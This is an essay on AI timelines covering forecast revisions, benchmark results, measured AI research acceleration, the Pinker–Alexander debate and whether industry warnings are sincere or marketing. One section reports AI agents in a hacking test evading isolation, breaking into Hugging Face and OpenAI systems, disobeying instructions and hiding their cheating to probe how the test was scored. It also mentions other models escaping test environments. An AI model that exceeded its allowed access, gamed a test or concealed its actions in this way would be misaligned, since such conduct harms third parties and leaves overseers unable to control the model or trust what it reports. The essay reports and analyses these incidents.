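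They have since changed their dates several times, in both directions. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecasts earlier because AI was getting better at long programming tasks faster than they had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts in August, but by November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had changed them substantially.

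| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely during 2027 |

An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It has a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder, so the jump in November is larger than it looks from the dates alone.

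Forecasters on the website Metaculus have moved the other way. Their median date for the first general AI system was 2031 in December 2024 and October 2032 by July 2026. Their definition requires, among other things, that the system can assemble a complicated model car, so the later date may reflect forecasters' views of robotics more than of the office work that most AGI forecasts concern.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that it had done so "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast may well have come true, but OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged the result. It next aims to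 build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What sceptics and experts missed

Sceptics have more often erred by expecting too little from AI, as have many experts without strong views on AGI. *Through a glass darkly* (Alexander, 2023) found that experts' predictions from 2016 had looked accurate, but that when the survey was repeated in 2022, experts often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot, judging by recent benchmark results. The same panel's median date for AGI, on a demanding definition, was 2050. Experts who underestimate next year's test scores may still be right about 2050, but their record is a reason to trust that date less.

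The people who build AI tests could include questions hard enough to stay difficult for years, but Zvi says they almost never have, because "everyone has radically underestimated progress".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson underestimated how far neural networks would go. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says that from about 2012 hardly anyone foresaw it, and that most AI experts missed it too. He also defends his younger self, arguing that Yudkowsky had warned about powerful AI but seems to have expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, whereas companies got most of the way by making neural networks bigger. Kurzweil did foresee roughly what happened, but he made so many other confident predictions that some were bound to come true.

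Believers were right that AI would improve enormously, and they deserve considerable credit for this over the sceptics who said it wouldn't. But they were often wrong about when and how it would improve. If someone predicted the speed of progress correctly for the wrong reasons, their success is not a good reason to trust their next prediction.

### What the tests measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the measure that forecasters use most, called a model's time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR at first found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again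 in 2026 or 2027, once the gains from the extra computing power companies were using for one kind of training had ended.

A model that fails half the time can't replace an employee, and the tasks are neater than most jobs. METR also warned in May 2026 that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland and colleagues admit their use of the measure has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without programmers, or whether any would.

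ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. In September, a reader told the computer scientist Cal Newport on his blog that AI had "completely solved" it. That month, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that managed its working memory using features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. Both scores are very large improvements in six months, but only the first is close to solving the test.

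FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best AI score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the research group Epoch AI corrected the set in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But those errors could not plausibly explain such a large rise.

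AI companies also claim to have solved famous open problems. Alexander states as a fact that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. Neither result should count as an AI achievement until independent mathematicians have checked the proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each solution, but it pays only after the solution has been published and a further two years have passed.

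All these tests are becoming less useful as AI improves. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest assessment of public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Sceptics can no longer point to the failures they used to cite, and believers can't tell from a perfect score how far a model is from doing a researcher's job.

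### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The forecasts that changed in November all depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. This loop can sustain itself only if each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the next one being harder to find.

Progress had sped up before AI could do much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which use a new method, invented by people, of working through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, "but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration in progress".

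The best evidence for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development comes from four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed staff and saw results for unreleased models, measured with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

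METR listed many of the weaknesses itself, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Public models alone don't clearly show a change in pace. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that before METR's report, a person could reasonably have thought that progress jumped once in the spring and otherwise followed the old trend.

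Outsiders also can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason is good if the finding is right. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR on the most important evidence, and METR, though it takes no money from AI companies, depends on them for access.

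Anthropic's employees guessed a much higher number in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing (METR, 2026). Even if the employees were right, a 12-fold gain for individuals had produced only a doubling for the company. Experiments still need computing power and time, however quickly somebody writes the code.

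Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

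Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. A forecast of 4% for something that then happens scores (1 − 0.04)², or about 0.92. So if METR is right, the group's model failed badly by being too cautious. If the overall acceleration is really 1.4 and AI still causes 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3, which leaves much less for the model to explain.

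The group then ran several simple projections, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It also took the model that had failed, kept only the runs that matched METR's estimates, and got earlier dates. Several of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic or on its employees' impressions, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group says it published quickly because of the urgency and may have made mistakes.

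On 18 November OpenAI published more detailed figures about itself in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeed 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Most researchers said that the main ideas behind the newest models had come from people. OpenAI's score on its own version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole field since late 2024.

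These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already driving its own improvement at every leading company. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, or its benchmark scores may exaggerate its progress. Mother Jones adds that recent gains also came from huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in about eight months, and nobody has shown that they are about to stop improving.

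Risk advocates disagree about timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, a lower estimate than Lifland and his colleagues give. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing all along.

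### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thinks formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards put-downs, and that bets should be about predictions people can verify. He denied calling Alexander names, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips.

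His first argument was that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. A machine therefore could not become all-knowing just by thinking, however fast it ran. In his view, people who fear superintelligence picture intelligence as a single scale of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine.

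Pinker has also argued for years that intelligence doesn't bring a wish for power. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that human tyrants want to dominate because of how natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and that engineers who build a mind from scratch don't need to put that desire in.

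Alexander answered on 6 October. He said he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and at some point such systems will pass humans. He accepted that progress would level off eventually but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. He also cited evidence that intelligence is partly a single general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets, often without special training in either.

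OpenAI's figures partly support both Pinker and Alexander. An agent that succeeds at 79% of one kind of research task and 25% of another fits Pinker's picture of a mechanism with strengths and weaknesses. But the success rates OpenAI tracked over time rose together, as Alexander would expect. Both could be right, and a machine with uneven abilities could still be better than people at most things that matter.

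Alexander then listed times when Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. The first was in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and the second was in an email debate in June 2022, when critics were pointing out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker and the AI critic Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker said of chatbots, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

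Alexander has the stronger case here. GPT-4 could add two and one, and later models do far harder mathematics. But Pinker had been more careful than the list suggests. Asked in 2022 whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI. The first half was a mild forecast that turned out wrong. The second half protects his main position from almost any result, which critics also accuse believers of doing.

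*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long reply published on 23 November, begins with a forecast of Alexander's. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", which has two endings. In one, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He adds that Alexander has given no date for this, but that the most likely year in "AI 2027" was 2027, then about six weeks away.

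Pinker can fairly hold Alexander responsible for a scenario he signed, but his wording could lead readers to expect the extinction in 2027, while the passage he quotes puts it in 2030. Alexander and his co-authors chose 2027 as the most likely year for very powerful AI to arrive. The world's survival to January 2028 would therefore be little evidence against a scenario in which most people die in 2030.

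Neither man's record shows whether AI is likely to kill anyone. Alexander was right that bigger models would be much more capable, which makes it more reasonable to listen to him on the next generation of models. But it doesn't show that such a model would want, or be able, to wipe out humanity. Risk advocates usually reply to the alpha-male argument that a machine can seek power without craving it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Their favourite example is now what happened in July.

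### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found ways to communicate and coordinate. Singal adds that they broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI didn't notice the agents' activity until Hugging Face reported it. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

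Risk advocates see this as a danger they had forecast. They have said for years that an AI could do harm without malice, by pursuing a goal in a way its makers never intended. The paperclip machine that Pinker finds preposterous is an exaggerated version of the same idea. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents behaved as if they wanted a better score, not dominance.

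Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames OpenAI. He says it took a common kind of software, "added a bunch of dangerous features, removed restrictions" and ran it with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He thinks OpenAI took the risk because its staff saw a high score on a hacking test as a step towards superintelligence, which he believes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic knows how to build. He allows that a planned share sale may also have played a part. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are.

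Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it notes that they disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating, and it treats software as dangerous whether or not it has a will of its own.

Newport is right that the company was negligent, since it ran over a thousand hacking agents and learned of a break-in from the victim. But negligence explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. They succeeded at something difficult that nobody had set them to do, and ordinary software rarely goes wrong in that way. When a self-driving car crashes, for example, it has failed at the task it was given.

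Risk advocates can't claim too much either. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, so it is not very surprising that they hacked, and breaking into one company is far less serious than taking over the world. The advocates had also forecast a kind of behaviour without saying when it would appear or how much damage it would do. One of Newport's readers objected that AI models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series had escaped from their test environments too. The risk advocates' explanation will look much better than Newport's if agents keep escaping at companies that secure their tests properly, and much worse if better security stops them.

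### When a date passes

People who compare AI forecasters to a sect often have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Festinger's team joined the group under false pretences. No flood came. According to the book, the most committed members then believed more firmly and began to seek converts, because it was too painful to admit that they had given up jobs and possessions for nothing.

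Thomas Kelly disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (*Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, 2025). Using recently opened archival papers of Festinger's, he argues that members were looking for converts well before the date and that most gave up their beliefs soon after it. Martin herself recanted. He also found that the researchers interfered heavily, making up psychic messages and, in Riecken's case, posing as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, most of the believers in the most famous example of doubling down changed their minds, and nobody should use it to predict how AI forecasters will behave.

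The AI Futures Project doesn't fit either version. When progress fell behind their scenario, its members moved the date back from 2027 but kept the expectation behind it. They moved the date forward again when the evidence changed, and explained each change. Their April post is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" People who were only protecting a prophecy would be unlikely to publish a grading in which measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the speed they predicted, or to admit that their own model had nearly ruled out what they now think has happened.

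But moving a date is also an easy way to keep a belief. Someone who always expects superintelligence in two or three years can revise the forecast every few months, with good reasons, and never have to ask whether it is coming at all. Zvi writes that "past predictive failures are not what is important", which is reasonable advice for planning next year but poor advice for deciding whom to trust. Forecasters can address this problem by saying in advance what would count against their belief. Lifland and colleagues come close, since their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be checked. They add the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The condition is fair, because they want companies to slow down, but it also gives them an excuse if no such researcher arrives that year.

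### Forecasts of extinction

A few warnings about disaster come with dates. According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Readers will be able to check by next May whether either has happened, but they can't score his forecast, because he gave no probability and "a reasonable chance" is consistent with neither happening.

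Forecasts of extinction are even harder to judge, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and evidence against a wrong one builds up slowly. If someone gives a 25% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years, spread evenly, each year carries a risk of 1.25 percentage points. After one year in which nothing happens, the chance of extinction in the remaining nineteen is 23.75 out of 98.75, or about 24%, so that year gives almost no support to a sceptic who is sure it won't happen. After ten such years, the believer's figure would still be about 14%.

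Some of the steps that lead there can be checked sooner. Within a year or two, people can find out whether AI systems do better research than humans, whether agents still break out of properly secured tests, and whether they try to avoid being switched off. If forecasters give a probability and a date for each of these, others can check their predictions before 2030.

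## Sincere conviction or sales talk

It will take a year or two to check even those early steps, and in the meantime many people judge a warning about AI by whether the speaker seems sincere. Critics of the industry give two answers that are hard to reconcile. Maréchal says AI leaders are true believers. Others say they are salesmen who talk about salvation and doom because it brings in customers, investors and friendly laws. The difference matters because a salesman will change his message when it stops working, while a believer may not.

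A conviction is sincere if the person who holds it would make sacrifices to act on it. Sales talk is a claim someone makes for its effect on the listener, whether or not they believe it. Either kind of claim can be true or false. For example, someone selling fire alarms may be right when they tell you your house is on fire.

Boosters' promises are easy to explain as sales talk, since an executive who says his product will cure cancer is advertising it. Warnings that the product may kill its customers are harder to explain this way, so most of the dispute is about them. If the warnings are marketing, people should have started giving them once they had something to sell, and should stop when the warnings cost them money. They should also sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says many executives do the reverse, toning down for the press the fears he has heard from them directly.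 "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote in the same post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He was in a position to know, having spent three years inside two of the companies, but nobody else can check those conversations.

### Who set the terms

In an essay for the British magazine *Prospect* in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that AI companies have built up a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else, and have done it so well that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He does not accuse the industry of simple fraud, but he thinks society has let it set the terms of the debate. Ball says the companies built the myth by using a public culture that is bad at questioning technologists and two centuries of stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers, from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*,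 in which mass-produced robots wipe out humanity.

Ball gives an example from the BBC's *Newsnight*. When Hinton said on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is dismayed that hardly anyone asked where such claims come from. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, similarly criticises "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists listen wide-eyed to industry boosters and doomers, and ignore the critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulations built around "a future fantasy" would distract from governing existing technology.

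Bender has a point, since knowing a great deal about what language models can do doesn't make the people who train them authorities on labour markets or the survival of the species. Ball is less convincing when he says that boosters and doomers are hard to tell apart because both proclaim the technology's awesome power, since boosters want fewer rules and doomers want more. His own account of the history also counts against the idea that the warnings began as marketing. He mentions that they were given years ago by Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI products. But his argument about framing still holds, because an industry can profit from a fear it didn't create.

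### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay of 15 October, separates three versions of the marketing accusation:

- **Hype:** an AI that is smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to run your office.
- **Distraction:** newspapers that write about extinction have less space for plagiarism and water use.
- **Regulatory capture:** if the product is so dangerous, the government should trust it only to a few large, well-connected companies and ban everyone else.

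He calls all of them clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He relies mainly on a survey for the views of outside experts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of this survey, which the group has run since 2016. The paper came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects machines to rule people permanently therefore gives the same answer as one who expects everyone to die.

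The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Alexander is therefore right, narrowly, that over half gave at least 10%.

According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About 760 people therefore gave a chance of at least 10%, which is less than 4% of those invited. Many of the others may agree, but we can't tell from the survey.

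People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked for this bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups that could be compared, but nobody knows what the people who never replied think about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method.

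Self-selection can change survey results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard a slightly altered version of the question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5%. Some of that gap comes from the altered wording and two years of progress in AI, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

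The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they said 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Someone who gives such answers has not worked out a forecast, and their estimate of the risk of extinction may be no firmer.

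Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" also goes further than the survey, which doesn't compare insiders with outsiders. Its authors think it includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. The respondents also differed from most risk advocates in what they wanted. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Most (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, but 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio also reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open-ended question. This supports Ball's view that the order of priorities in the headlines differs from that of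 most of the field.

Opinion may have shifted since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. But experts still disagree widely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought the evidence for it was very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

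Despite its faults, the survey refutes the idea that only people with a product to sell are afraid of AI. Hundreds of researchers, most of them academics according to Alexander, gave a chance of catastrophe that would be intolerable in any other technology. He also cites Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. He is wrong about Hinton, who had to quit Google to speak freely. But of the three, only LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company, which is worth $3 billion.

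### What company leaders used to say

Alexander says that AI company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main example is Amodei, who joined a long discussion about the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 27 October 2013, before OpenAI existed. MIRI's summary (2014) lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

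In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei took the subject seriously but mostly argued for reassurance. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei thought this would be "a very strangely written AI", because a machine clever enough to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. He suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would misunderstand the world so badly that they would fail before they threatened anyone. He also expected that people could catch a dangerous plan by having the AI print its predictions and reasoning.

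He did think the danger lay in an AI that built people's reactions to it into its own plans, though, and he proposed precautions, such as storing as little as possible in the machine's memory between tasks. This is good evidence that he cared about the problem when there was no money in it for him, but not that he was giving the same warnings then as today.

By 2017 Amodei was much closer to them. In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he said he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, on a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He feared a race in which companies would neglect safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His outlook was still fairly practical. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) records his view that the most valuable safety research would also help with current problems.

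Also in 2017, Amodei hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. In a presentation to executives, Hedley outlined how a coalition of AI laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. The presentation is probably Alexander's best evidence, because Hedley made it for colleagues rather than customers. Its plan also resembles what Amodei proposed in public nine years later.

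Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" the year before. So the fear came before the companies, and for some founders it was a reason to start one. This doesn't explain why they repeat it now. Amodei's public alarm grew along with his stake in the industry, but AI also became far more capable over those years, so the timing is consistent with either self-interest or sincere concern.

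### What people gave up

It is easier to believe someone who loses money by speaking. Alexander's clearest case is Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions too. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, so he gave up money he expected to earn rather than money he already had, but few people would find that easy.

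Christiano is a more awkward example because he no longer counts as an outsider. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and he still sounds worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, however, he was on OpenAI's board.

These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them were sincere, but much weaker evidence that the executives who stayed are, and the marketing accusation is mostly about executives. Amodei also left OpenAI, but the company he then started has made him very rich.

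### Whether a plot would be foolish

Warning of catastrophe to create hype looks like a foolish business plan. A company that wants to show how clever its AI is can boast about mathematics or programming, without giving legislators a reason to ban it. LeCun's company has attracted billions without a leader who predicts the end of the world. A milder version of the hype theory is more plausible: one company gains by frightening people about AI in general and presenting itself as the careful one. Anthropic has a reputation for being careful, and nervous customers may prefer it.

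A company that talked about extinction to distract people from smaller harms would also be taking a large risk, because politicians who see AI as dangerous may regulate all of it. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also worried about deepfakes and rogue machines at the same time. Stilgoe's complaint is still reasonable, because people can focus on the wrong harms without anyone planning it.

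The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable. Large companies in many industries have supported rules that cost their smaller rivals more. The economist Bruce Yandle called the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists wanted people to stop drinking, and the bootleggers wanted shops closed so that people would buy from them instead. Amodei's proposals could work the same way. Anthropic can afford compulsory audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and limits on chip exports to China would hold back some of its competitors.

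A limit on how fast the most capable models can be developed would restrict Anthropic before it restricted any smaller company, and a law could exempt companies below a certain size. Whether such a law protects the public or the incumbents depends mainly on its provisions. Legislators can judge those from the draft without knowing whether Amodei is sincere in proposing it.

### Believers who are paid to believe

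Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but in AI they may be the same, which is roughly what Ball suspects when he says that the industry has come to believe its own myth. This can happen without anyone lying. As an invented example, suppose 20 out of 100 AI researchers expect superintelligence soon. Half of those 20 join leading laboratories because they think nothing matters more, and 8 of the other 80 join for the salary or the interesting work. Of the laboratories' 18 new employees, 10 (56%) are believers, compared with 20% of the whole field. All 10 are sincere, but the laboratories would have just as many believers if superintelligence were a century away.

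Money can also influence what people conclude from a sincere fear. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could decide to stop building it, or could decide that careful people like themselves should build it first, which they can be paid to do. Irving, who used to work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about a half, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate when they treat their problem as purely one of coordination, and that they could simply stop on their own. He was criticizing their reasoning, and did not say they were faking their fear. But Alexander also wants the careful companies to stay ahead, and he doesn't run one, so a person can reach the second conclusion without being paid for it.

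Researchers who leave can also benefit, since those who resign with a warning become far better known than those who resign quietly. Coxon's post about executives' private fears had 24 million views. That is no reason to think he was insincere, but it does mean the public hears more from people with frightening things to say than from colleagues who think everything will probably be fine.

The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the group is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he considers absurdly high,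 and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. He may be honest and still be wrong about the risk or how much his work reduces it. When marketing comes up, his colleague Mary Phuong encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

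## How much investment and public money depends on belief in AGI

People who buy shares in an AI company have to judge whether they will get their money back, not whether its executives are sincere. Their return depends on how much AI has to improve first. Some spending would pay off through ordinary demand from customers who want chatbots and coding tools much like today's. Other spending is a bet on AGI, because it pays off only if AGI arrives and investors get a share of what it earns. A lot of spending falls between the two, because it requires demand to grow quickly for years but doesn't require machines that match people at everything.

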